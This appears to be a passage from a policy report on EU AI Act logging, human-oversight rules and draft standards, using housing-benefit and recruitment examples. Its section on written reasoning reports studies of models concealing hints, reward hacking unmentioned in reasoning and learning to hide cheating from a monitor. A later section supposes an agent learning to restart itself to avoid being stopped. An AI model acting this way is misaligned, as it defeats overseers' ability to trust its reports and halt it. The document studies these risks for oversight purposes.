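Answering the last question requires many logs and someone to compare them with the forms. Suppose the council finds 300 claims in which the agent used the wrong household size. If these were random slips, one might expect about half to make the household too small. If 270 do, the agent's errors tend to produce refusals. The logs would show that tendency but not its cause. The agent's training may have rewarded something the provider did not intend, or the scanner may be losing the last line of the form, where people list their youngest child.

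All this assumes that the log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) adds three conditions to established audit practice for checking claims about agents. It uses a formal model to prove when a missing condition makes a claim impossible to support. One condition is that something other than the agent records its actions, as the income register's own access log could do for the council. Another is that any approval comes before the action and applies to its exact details, so permission to refuse claim 4417 cannot cover claim 4418.

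The remaining condition is that auditors check completeness separately from integrity. A digital seal can prove that nobody has altered the entries in a log, but not that the log records every action the agent took. CEN's draft blurs this distinction by defining integrity as "accuracy and completeness", a definition from an older information security standard.

Logs are even harder to keep complete when several agents share the work. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) warns that no single log then captures the whole decision. If one agent reads the form and another does the calculation, the third family member may be left out of the data passed between them, and each log may still look correct on its own.

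*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes regulators as converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct a chain of decisions. This goes further than the text of the EU AI Act, since Article 12 explicitly requires only that logging be automatic. Whether it also requires the other two qualities depends on how "appropriate" traceability is interpreted.

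Some researchers argue that even better system logs would not be enough. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual records of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient for conformity, because many serious failures occur between people and software. The caseworker may have assumed that the agent had counted the children, while the agent's designers assumed that she would. Such failures are a fair concern, but Article 12 hardly supports the conclusion that the usual records are legally insufficient. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues more carefully that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty but can still fail to support the human oversight required by Article 14. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) likewise treats keeping a log and overseeing a system as separate duties.

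### Written reasoning as a record

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a provider could log that text to show why an agent refused a claim. US credit law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, and *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* concludes that an agent's audit trail must contain enough information to reconstruct those reasons, which ordinary operating data does not.

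However, a model's written reasoning may not give the real reason for its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

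The hint might be an old note in the council's files in which a clerk suspected fraud. The agent could refuse the claim because of that note but explain the refusal in three sensible paragraphs about income.

The same team also trained a model in settings where a flawed scoring system rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings the exploit appeared in its written record less than 2% of the time. This is more worrying for anyone who wants to know a system's goals, because training had produced a goal that the record almost never revealed.

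Results look better in tests without planted hints. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of questions such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered "yes" to both and wrote a plausible argument each time. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself this way in 13% of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning did so in only 0.04%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also usually left out the planted hints when explaining its answers, so a model's reasons can evidently be consistent but incomplete. These models are all long out of date, and the figures may not hold for current ones.

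Written reasoning can still be worth keeping. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised the monitored model during training for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. A provider that trains its agent to produce reasons auditors like could make the logged reasoning useless in the same way.

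An experiment would be better evidence about the disputed claim than the agent's account. The provider could delete the clerk's note, run the claim again several times and see whether the refusals stop. It would need the original inputs and the same version of the model.

### Privacy, trade secrets and storage

A good log of benefit claims also contains details of people's incomes, families and health. ISO/IEC 24970 provides for de-identification, which removes the link between a record and a person. According to VDE, outsiders get access only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. The council could replace names with codes and keep the key separately. Its analysts could then study the household-size errors without learning who had claimed, though the council would need the key when a claimant appealed.

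Agents make this harder because their work often involves more than one company. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the organisations involved have no shared mechanism for combining their evidence, and that each has its own duties under data protection law. One possible remedy is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. An agent's operator could use one to show that a person had authorised an action without identifying them. The paper lists this among the open problems.

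Some companies protect their trade secrets by showing customers only a summary of a model's written reasoning, because competitors can use the full text to train their own models. The council's software supplier could then log only the summary, which is one step further from whatever produced the answer. The Act partly addresses this problem. Authorities can demand the logs that a provider controls, but must treat them as confidential. The amended Article 25 also requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply.

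Cost is a weaker objection, at least for text. If each claim leaves 50 kilobytes of log, 200,000 claims a year take up 10 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. But one video camera recording at 4 megabits per second produces about 43 gigabytes a day, or nearly 8 terabytes in six months. ISO/IEC 24970 also warns that logging can slow a system down, and it lets providers cite limited storage if they justify it.

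Recording a language model's internal calculations would take far more storage. A model with 80 layers that produces 8,000 numbers per layer for every token, at two bytes each, would generate 1.28 megabytes per token, or 6.4 gigabytes for a claim of 5,000 tokens. Keeping the inputs and recalculating the rest when a dispute arises takes much less storage, but it works only while somebody still has the old model, and Article 12 does not require anyone to keep it.

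## Human oversight: from keeping control to designing an interface

In the housing example, caseworker 17 approved the refusal 37 seconds after the agent wrongly recommended it. The log proves that a person took part in the decision, but not that she oversaw the agent.

The 2019 Guidelines described three ways for people to keep control of an AI system. With a human *in the loop*, someone can intervene in every decision the system makes. With a human *on the loop*, people can intervene during the system's design and monitor it in operation. With a human *in command*, people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide whether, when and how to use it.

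The High-Level Expert Group admitted that a human in the loop is often neither possible nor desirable. Cost is one reason. Spending ten minutes on each of 200,000 claims a year would take the council's caseworkers about 33,000 hours, the work of some twenty people. Approving them at 37 seconds each would take little more than one person, and a council that bought the software to save money has an obvious reason to prefer the faster pace.

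A human in command has a broader job. The town's elected councillors could decide, for instance, that no software should recommend refusals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a related role, a human "over the loop" who sets objectives and reviews overall results. That person could notice that the agent's household-size errors mostly lead to refusals, a pattern no caseworker would see from a single claim.

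Under the group's rule, weaker oversight requires more testing and stricter governance. The testing was meant to make up for the weak oversight, as in the draft's sentence on sparse feedback, which was later dropped.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, human oversight under the Act should prevent or minimise risks, particularly those that persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. Oversight measures must also match the system's risks, context and "level of autonomy", so a more autonomous system needs more oversight. However, the article has no counterpart to the 2019 rule for systems that people can hardly oversee.

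### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the product where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Either way, the people in charge of oversight must be able to do five things:

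| Ability (point of paragraph 4) | In the housing office |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies (a) | The caseworker knows that the agent misreads some scanned forms, and can see when refusals suddenly rise. |
| Remain aware of automation bias (b) | She remembers that a hundred correct recommendations do not make the next one correct. |
| Interpret the output correctly (c) | She knows that "income above the limit" depends on the household size the agent entered. |
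| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output (d) | She can process a claim by hand or grant one that the agent would refuse. |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely (e) | She can halt the agent without leaving half its refusal letters in the post. |

All five apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". They are also abilities, so the provider must make an override possible but need not show that anyone ever uses it. Point (d) keeps part of the 2019 idea of command by letting a caseworker decline to use the system "in any particular situation". The article does not cover whether the council should automate benefit decisions at all.

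Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that it is the only psychological bias the Act names, and they know of no earlier EU law that names one. The phrase was already in the Commission's 2021 proposal. Parliament had earlier referred to experiments in which people trusted AI over their own judgement, but the final preamble does not explain the problem.

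The Act requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, which is easier than reducing it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a sentence in the manual is not enough, because paragraph 1 requires oversight to be effective and a warning that changes nobody's behaviour achieves nothing. This is a good argument, but a provider could reply that legislators would have asked for a reduction in bias if they had wanted one. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that a provider worried about the rule might design an interface that encourages people to reject good advice. Some claimants would then lose benefits because a caseworker overrode a correct approval.

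### The employer's share of the work

Article 26(2), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. The deployer must also suspend the system and tell the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk of the kind the Act covers.

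These duties matter because many causes of automation bias arise in the deployer's office. Laux and Ruschemeier list tiredness, workload, training, accountability and the social environment among the causes psychologists have identified. The software company controls the screen and the instructions, but it can't stop the council from giving each caseworker 400 claims a day. Yet Article 26 does not mention automation bias and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could read the two articles together and make the council responsible for the causes it controls.

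Proving a breach would be hard. One mistaken approval doesn't show automation bias, since the caseworker may have misread the form. An expert witness could instead use the logs to look for patterns, for example in the time between recommendation and approval. Several hundred approvals at 37 seconds each would count against the council.

In other cases nobody agrees on what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring tool whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. Ten women and ten men apply, and the tool selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the tool falls short of the promised 80%. But selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and a recruiter might reasonably see no unfairness in such small numbers. The provider's threshold doesn't bind the recruiter,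 because EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed percentage.

### Two people for a face match

As an extra safeguard for remote biometric identification, a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. In the earlier example, officers 2207 and 3141 would each have to compare the shop's camera still with the custody photograph before anyone made an arrest.

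However, the two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In these fields, a false match can lead to detention or deportation. The police might therefore need only one officer to check a match, while a shopping centre lawfully using such a system would still need two people.

### The draft standard on oversight

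JTC 21's draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is more specific. DIN published the German edition on 7 August 2026 and held its public enquiry until 7 October. The DIN table of contents shows which subjects the drafters considered important enough for their own clause.

One clause covers the "reaction timeframe", the time a person has to step in before harm occurs. A caseworker has several hours if the council posts refusal letters overnight, while an operator may have seconds if an AI system controls pressure in a gas network. Another clause covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The 2019 rule was meant for such cases, and the drafters could use this clause to bring back the rule's requirement for more testing.

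The drafters divide oversight measures into three categories, which differ in timing:

- Retrospective review: a supervisor rechecks a sample of last month's refusals.
- Alert-triggered intervention: the software notifies a caseworker when the household size on the form differs from the one in the calculator.
- Continuous monitoring: someone watches the agent's work as it happens.

None of these headings closely matches the human in the loop, who decides each case before the decision takes effect. The drafters seem to reserve this stricter form of oversight for biometric systems, where one clause covers "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs". Another requires ways of keeping the reviewers independent, which is sensible because a second officer who can see that the first has already confirmed a match provides little independent checking.

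The standard also distinguishes four functions that Article 14 mentions only in passing. A caseworker *disregards* a recommendation when she decides as if she had never seen it, and *overrides* it when she replaces the agent's decision with her own. She *reverses* a decision when she undoes it after it has taken effect, which is easy for a payment and much harder for an eviction. A *safe-state transition* stops the system without causing new harm. The housing agent could, for example, return unfinished claims to a human queue instead of leaving them open until a deadline passes.

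The draft contains one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. Testing would go further than the wording of the Act, and comes closer to Laux and Ruschemeier's proposal that standards refer to current research. The software company could, for instance, add 50 wrongly decided claims to the caseworkers' queue and count how many they catch. But both clauses and the one after them start on page 21, so the draft can only contain a few paragraphs on the subject. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works, and those few paragraphs could call for either.

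The draft has clauses on overload and on measures that the deployer carries out, including limits on the risk that may remain. But according to its DIN abstract, it is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so the council will probably still decide its own staffing.

### The case against relying on overseers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that this whole approach has two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do the job these policies give them. Second, as a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. If the housing agent wrongly refuses a family, the software company can point to the caseworker who approved the refusal, and the council can point to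 its oversight procedure.

Green would place the burden on institutions instead. A public agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. This is close to the "human in command" of the 2019 guidelines, the form of oversight that Article 14 mostly leaves out.

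Whether Green is right depends largely on how well people catch an AI system's mistakes. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the largest of the recent experiments, asked 2,784 people recruited online to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the AI's suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

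Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that took an understanding of what counts as an emission to spot. A caseworker might similarly notice a mistyped income but miss that the agent had applied the wrong definition of a household. The second mistake is more worrying because the agent would repeat it in every similar claim.

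A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, though it was only 75 pence. People who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it. Beck and colleagues also found that people flagged fewer errors if they then had to supply the correct figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reasonably cites this result as evidence that people take shortcuts, but the participants who had to supply the figure also made fewer unnecessary corrections. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for those who only had to flag an error.

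### Experiments with biased advice

Discrimination is harder to find than a wrong number because each decision can look reasonable on its own. *BiasLab* (2026) cites a study in which people chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates when working alone. When a racially biased AI advised them, they picked the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study from the European Commission's research centre, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 Italians and Germans add up numbers against the clock and play a game about repaying a loan. They then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model, which strongly favoured men, used gender and nationality among its inputs, while a "fair" model used neither. Finally, 1,411 human resources and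 banking professionals each made 12 choices between two applicants, with advice from one of the models or no advice.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model, which was discriminatory, as the fair one, even though the researchers had shown them the generic model's preferences and told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The fair model reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality, because people adjusted its advice to suit their own preferences. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded in its summary of the experiment that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

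The experiment is strong evidence that a warning does not work by itself, but weaker evidence that people are incapable of oversight, because the participants had a reason to accept the biased advice. Their pay depended on how well their chosen applicants performed, and the generic hiring model predicted performance with 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for the fair one. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. They may have understood the problem well. Recruiters in real companies face a similar choice, so Article 14 would need to give them a reason to act against bias as well as make them aware of it.

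Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared two interface designs with 290 participants. One recommends an answer, and the other helps people weigh the evidence for different hypotheses. People performed equally well with both, but the recommendations led them to demand less evidence before deciding, and this changed which mistakes they made.

A caseworker who gets 10 claims in 100 wrong might wrongly refuse five and wrongly approve five with one design, but wrongly refuse nine and wrongly approve one with the other. Her accuracy is 90% both times, so a test that only counted errors would show no difference, even though four more families would go without benefits. Experts were just as susceptible to this shift as novices.

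### What better design, training and authority can do

The main reply to Green is that many experiments did not test experts on tasks from their own field. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not used experts doing tasks from their own field. Most of the others used online workers with no stake in the result, or experts doing unfamiliar tasks. Three studies found automation bias among experts at familiar work, but it was much weaker. Thirteen studies are not many, and Benk and Miller's experts are a counterexample of sorts, but the pattern is plausible, because a caseworker who has handled housing claims for ten years knows what a family's bank statement looks like.

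Training may help too. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and members of the public did identification tasks with an AI adviser that was sometimes wrong. On easy tasks, cadets followed wrong advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. Background knowledge of AI made no clear difference. However, people were not randomly assigned to West Point, so the gap may partly reflect who gets in. Even the cadets' error rate on easy tasks would make human review a weak final safeguard.

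Real recruiters gave somewhat better results. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) studied the Danish recruitment company Jobindex, using a score on which higher numbers mean fairer treatment of men and women. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. The score rose to 0.791 when recruiters reviewed the recommendations, and to 0.813 when they ignored them and searched by hand. The fairest results came when recruiters searched by hand *after* looking at the AI's suggestions. This suggests that a recruiter who reviews a list and then keeps looking is a better safeguard than one who can only approve or reject it, although the study was not a randomised experiment.

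Explanations can be more specific than a general warning. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants made parole decisions alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus an explanation of how fair that advice was. The explanations made the decisions fairer. This seems to conflict with the Commission's experiment, where people also learned about the AI's bias, but the two studies used different tasks and presented the information differently, and either difference could explain the different results.

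Experimenters have studied authority less than training or design. Gaudeul's participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that oversight is an organisational problem before it is an interface problem. The council could tell caseworkers that they will never have to justify an override more fully than an approval, and stop measuring them by claims per hour. Neither change needs new software. Article 26 could support both, but prEN 18229-3 is the wrong place to look for them because it is mainly for providers.

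Green's first claim is too sweeping, since some people do improve on an AI system's decisions. The second claim holds up better. Only evidence from the workplace can show whether a particular group of overseers does the job well, and the Act lets a council rely on them without collecting that evidence.

### A system that stops when told

Article 14 includes provisions for an overseer who fails, but none for a system that keeps running after someone presses stop. Point (e) treats stopping as a function that the provider builds and the caseworker operates, like the emergency stop on a lathe.

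For most products on the high-risk list, this is reasonable. The CV sorter produces a ranking when a recruiter asks for one and does nothing in between. An agent is harder to stop cleanly, because it may already have sent letters, started other programs or passed work to other agents. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the Act's oversight rules seem ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without people. They describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to staff who asked. A manager could have overridden any one sale, but each looked harmless, and the problem lay in the series as a whole.

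AI safety researchers also worry that a system could learn to avoid being stopped. Suppose the housing agent's training rewarded it for clearing as many claims as possible. A stopped agent clears no claims, so if the agent found a way to restart itself during training, the reward would reinforce that behaviour. A provider whose product restarted itself after being stopped would arguably breach point (e), because the stop procedure has to work. But the article doesn't require anyone to test whether the agent behaves the same way when stopping would reduce its reward, and an ordinary check of the button might not reveal the problem. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models do deal with loss of control.

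### Oversight of work that people cannot judge

In AI safety research, "oversight" usually covers more than a caseworker at a screen, including the feedback that shapes a model during training, when people or other models judge its answers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* used the term "scalable oversight" for systems that people can rarely check. Researchers now also use it for work that people can't easily judge at all, such as a long proof or a large computer program.

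| | Article 14 | Scalable oversight |
|---|---|---|
| What people supervise | A finished product in use | A model in training, and often in use as well |
| Who supervises | The deployer's staff | Trainers and researchers, often with help from other AI systems |
| Main difficulty | People may stop checking | People may check carefully and still be wrong |
| Effect of a missed error | A wrong decision | The model may learn to make the same error again |

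The last row makes Beck's results more serious. If the people who train a model catch 31% of its conceptual errors, they approve the other 69%, and training rewards the model for them. Professional trainers would presumably do better than online workers reading emissions tables, but they also judge harder material. A model trained this way could learn to produce answers that look right to its supervisors even when they are wrong, and those answers would look right to the caseworker too.

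*Confirmation bias* (2025) connects the two meanings. It reports two studies of people judging answers with help from an AI they knew was usually, but not always, correct. A caseworker under Article 14 is in the same position. The paper concludes that it is not simple to give such judges useful help, and proposes training models on the methods of the most successful judges. If that worked, a few good overseers could improve the feedback for many later models.

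*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* summarises philosophers' stricter test for control in two conditions. The first is that a system's behaviour must respond to people's reasons. The CV sorter that favours rowers fails this condition even if the recruiter can always override it, because no one had a reason to prefer rowers. Article 14 is mostly about the second condition, that someone must be able to trace the system's behaviour to a person who understood the system and could influence it.

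Point (c) of Article 14 requires overseers to be able to interpret the output correctly, which assumes that they can tell what a correct output looks like. A caseworker can check a household size against the form. But if the agent flagged a claimant for fraud based on 3,000 bank transactions, the caseworker would have to go through them herself or use another AI system to check them, and someone would then have to oversee that system.

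## Who writes the standards, and what the first ones require

The drafts on robustness, logging and human oversight all come from JTC 21, the committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the Act. The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, in M/593, while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the law. In June 2025 it replaced that request with M/613 so that the standards would match the text as enacted.

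### What the Commission ordered

Both requests cover the same ten areas. Eight correspond to the requirements for the system itself: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The other two are the provider's quality management and the conformity assessment. Technical documentation has no standard of its own, so the other standards have to cover it, particularly the one on quality management.

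The European Commission wrote two sentences on logging, as it did on robustness. The standard must contain specifications for record-keeping that cover everything in Article 12. The Commission did not specify which events to log or how much detail a log needs.

They were much more specific about the form of the standards. Each one must include an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements and lists any relevant requirements the standard doesn't cover. Where a standard defines a term differently from the Act, the Act's definition prevails. Drafters should also avoid making one standard depend on a second that depends on a third. These rules help a company see which legal duties a standard covers, but they don't help anyone decide how robust a particular system, such as a CV sorter, should be.

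Parts of the request seem to have been written in a hurry. According to the request, section 2.5 contains specific requirements for sectoral rules on human oversight, but that section has only the usual two sentences.

### Why the drafts were late

The first deadline was April 2025, but CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays in September 2024, and the Commission accepted that the subject was "technically complex and novel". The timing of the first request probably made the work harder, because the drafters spent their first year working from a bill that legislators were still changing.

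The European Commission ruled out adopting ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard on managing AI, because its concept of risk and its overall objective differed too much from the Act's. Adopting it would have saved a lot of work on quality management. ISO management standards generally treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so a lawsuit from a rejected applicant is a risk to the company, whereas under the Act the risk is the harm to the applicant.

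In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. Problems like these take more than two months to fix, especially in a committee that works by consensus.

The exceptional measures of October 2025 allowed some drafts to skip the formal vote. Under the same measures, a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts before returning them to the working groups. Using this small group probably saves more time than skipping a vote, but it also gives a few people more influence over texts that were already controversial. The quality management standard still went to a formal vote, which closed on 11 June 2026 according to its catalogue entry.

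The ten areas had reached very different stages:

| Area | Standard | Stage and date |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal, 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft for public enquiry, May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Submitted to enquiry, 28 May 2026; publication planned for 30 May 2027 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | German enquiry closed, 7 October 2026 |
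| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Draft planned for January 2027 |
| Accuracy | EN 18229-4 | Project started, 4 August 2026 |
| Robustness | EN 18229-5 | Project started, 4 August 2026 |
| Data | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | In preparation, October 2025 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In preparation, October 2025 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In preparation, October 2025 |

The letters "prEN" mark a draft. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, three months before the planned publication of the logging standard, so the Commission will probably have to extend the request or issue a third one.

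### The first standard to take effect

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, a standard on quality management, on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, the standard took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

It changes rather less than that. The annex to the October 2025 draft shows which duties the drafters meant it to cover:

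| Provision of the Act | Presumption under the draft |
|---|---|
| Article 17(1): a quality management system with 13 listed elements | Yes, but the risk management element counts only if the provider's risk management meets Article 9 |
| Article 11(1), first sentence: technical documentation before sale | Yes |
| Article 17(2): adjusting the system to the provider's size | No |
| Article 72: monitoring after sale | Yes in the draft, but reportedly not in the published version |
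| Articles 9, 10 and 12 to 15: risk management, data, logging, transparency, oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | No |

A company that follows EN 18286 is therefore presumed to have proper procedures for testing its CV sorter, but it must still produce its own evidence that the sorter is robust.

In the draft, CEN-CENELEC defined "quality" as fulfilling regulatory requirements, and noted that ISO 9001, the best-known quality management standard, also includes customers' expectations. Under the draft's definition, the CV sorter could fully meet the quality requirement even if recruiters hated it.

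### What an auditor would check

The draft requires the company to write its quality documentation for auditors. For the CV sorter, the auditor might be a member of the company's own staff, since no outside body has to take part. Under the October 2025 draft, an audit could go like this:

| The auditor asks for | The company shows | What the auditor still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| A test plan with limits for passing | At least 88% accuracy on 2,000 test CVs | Whether 88% is good enough |
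| A link between the version on sale and its documents | Version 3.2, with the language model and data it uses | Whether version 3.2 treats applicants better than 3.1 |
| Criteria for choosing suppliers | A scorecard for companies that sell language models | What the chosen model learned in training |
| A definition of when monitoring has found a breach | A fall in accuracy of three points within a quarter | Whether the mistakes always affect the same people |
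| A procedure for serious incidents | A named contact and the reporting deadlines | Whether anyone would recognise an incident |

The reporting deadlines are two days for incidents involving critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen for anything else. If the company finds a fault in one product, it must also check its other AI systems for the same fault. This rule is useful for a firm that builds several tools on one language model.

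The draft also brings back reproducibility, which the legislators had left out of the high-risk requirements. It requires test procedures to be reproducible, "in particular by setting out the conditions for testing". As in the Code of Practice, this applies only to the test. The clause is weaker than the Code in that it doesn't mention outsiders who could check or repeat the test. Still, a company that follows it would have to record how it got any test result it reports.

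Some of the most useful ideas in the draft are optional. In standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. One example calls consulting workers "essential" when a company develops a recruitment tool, but the clause it illustrates says only that the provider "should consider" consultation. The draft also says that the provider "can" set up a confidential channel for employees who have concerns about a system.

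### Why procedures came first

A rule about procedures can apply to very different products. Makers of CV-sorting software and makers of tumour detectors both need a test plan with a pass threshold, although the thresholds should differ. The drafters also had existing standards to copy. Two annexes match the draft's main clauses to ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001, and the draft reuses parts of ISO/IEC 42001 even though the Commission had found that standard unsuitable as a whole.

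Procedures are also easier to audit. An auditor can see whether a test plan exists, who approved it and whether the results met the limit, but judging whether the limit protects applicants takes knowledge of recruitment, statistics and discrimination law. A committee probably also finds it easier to agree that every company must write down an acceptable error rate than to agree on the rate.

Under the Commission's own checklist for reviewing standards, as described in its reply to the Ombudsman, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. EN 18286 could hardly comply, because Article 17 regulates the company, and the draft has one clause on competence and another on resources. As a result, EN 18286, the first cited standard, is a poor guide to whether JTC 21 can specify how an AI system should behave.

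Procedures are still useful. A routine check for foreseeable changes would have caught the tumour detector's problem with the new scanner. But procedures help much less when everyone has done their job and the limit itself was wrong.

### Risk management under Article 9

Article 9 requires providers to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of a high-risk system, estimate and evaluate them, and take measures against them. Providers must continue this process for as long as the system is in use. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design or development, or by giving adequate technical information.

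JTC 21's draft standard prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is based on "product-safety-focused risk management". Like the Act, it defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It covers harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and includes damage to property or the environment when that damage can affect those interests. It does not cover risks to the provider's own organisation.

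According to its scope clause, the standard requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

Suppose the CV sorter has learned from past hiring decisions to mark down people with a long gap in their employment. The draft's contents list gives the steps, and the company could apply them like this:

1. *Criteria.* The company decides that at most 1% of suitable applicants with a career gap may miss an interview because of it.
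2. *Identification.* The hazard is the learned link between gaps and rejection. It leads to a hazardous situation when a mother who took three years off applies, the sorter ranks her 250th and the recruiter reads only the top twenty. The harm is that she loses a fair chance at the job.
3. *Estimation.* The company takes 1,000 CVs that would earn an interview and adds a gap to each. Sixty now miss the cut, which is 6%. To judge severity, the company considers how many people this affects and whether anyone can undo the harm.
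4. *Evaluation.* 6% is above the limit of 1%, so the company has to act.
5. *Control.* Article 9 puts changes to the design first. The company retrains the sorter without employment dates, and the figure falls to 2%. It then adds a second list for the recruiter, showing strong applicants whom the sorter ranked low, which brings the figure to 0.8%. Finally, it explains the remaining problem in the instructions.
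6. *Remaining risk.* The company checks that 0.8% is acceptable, adds up what is left of all the hazards and judges the total.
7. *Review.* After the sale, it collects complaints and data from employers and starts again if the figure rises.

The process is sensible, and a company that followed it honestly would sell a better product. But the outcome depends almost entirely on the first step. With a limit of 7%, the sorter would have passed at step 4 without any changes. The Act gives applicants some protection against this, because Article 9 separately requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. A regulator could also argue that 7% was never an objective criterion, and the draft's annex on evidence for such criteria may make that argument easier.

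The approach comes from medical devices. ISO 14971, the main risk management standard for them, contains almost the same sentence about not specifying acceptable levels, and manufacturers have worked with it for years. That precedent is less reassuring for the CV sorter. Unlike a patient with a new heart valve, the rejected applicant bears the risk without getting any benefit. The company that chose the 1% also assesses its own product, whereas an outside body examines the riskier medical devices before sale.

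The Commission will have to decide whether this is good enough for a cited standard. Its checklist calls for requirements clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. CEN and CENELEC could reply that they have standardised the method of choosing, which the request allows.

The risk management draft makes the logging standard part of its own requirements, and the logging draft does the same with parts of ISO/IEC 24970. The Commission had told the drafters to avoid such chains of references. A small company that wanted to follow the rules on risk might have to buy all three documents.

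### Hazards from a system's own objectives

The free pages of the draft mention a system's objectives only once, in the definition of an AI system copied from the Act, and don't list them as a source of hazards. The clause on identifying hazards and the roughly five-page annex of examples are in the paid part.

The definition of a hazard as any "potential source of harm" is broad enough to include a sorter's learned preference for rowers, just as it includes a faulty sensor. The definition of foreseeable misuse is less helpful. It covers human behaviour and interaction with other systems, including other AI systems, but a sorter that favours rowers while the recruiter uses it exactly as instructed isn't being misused.

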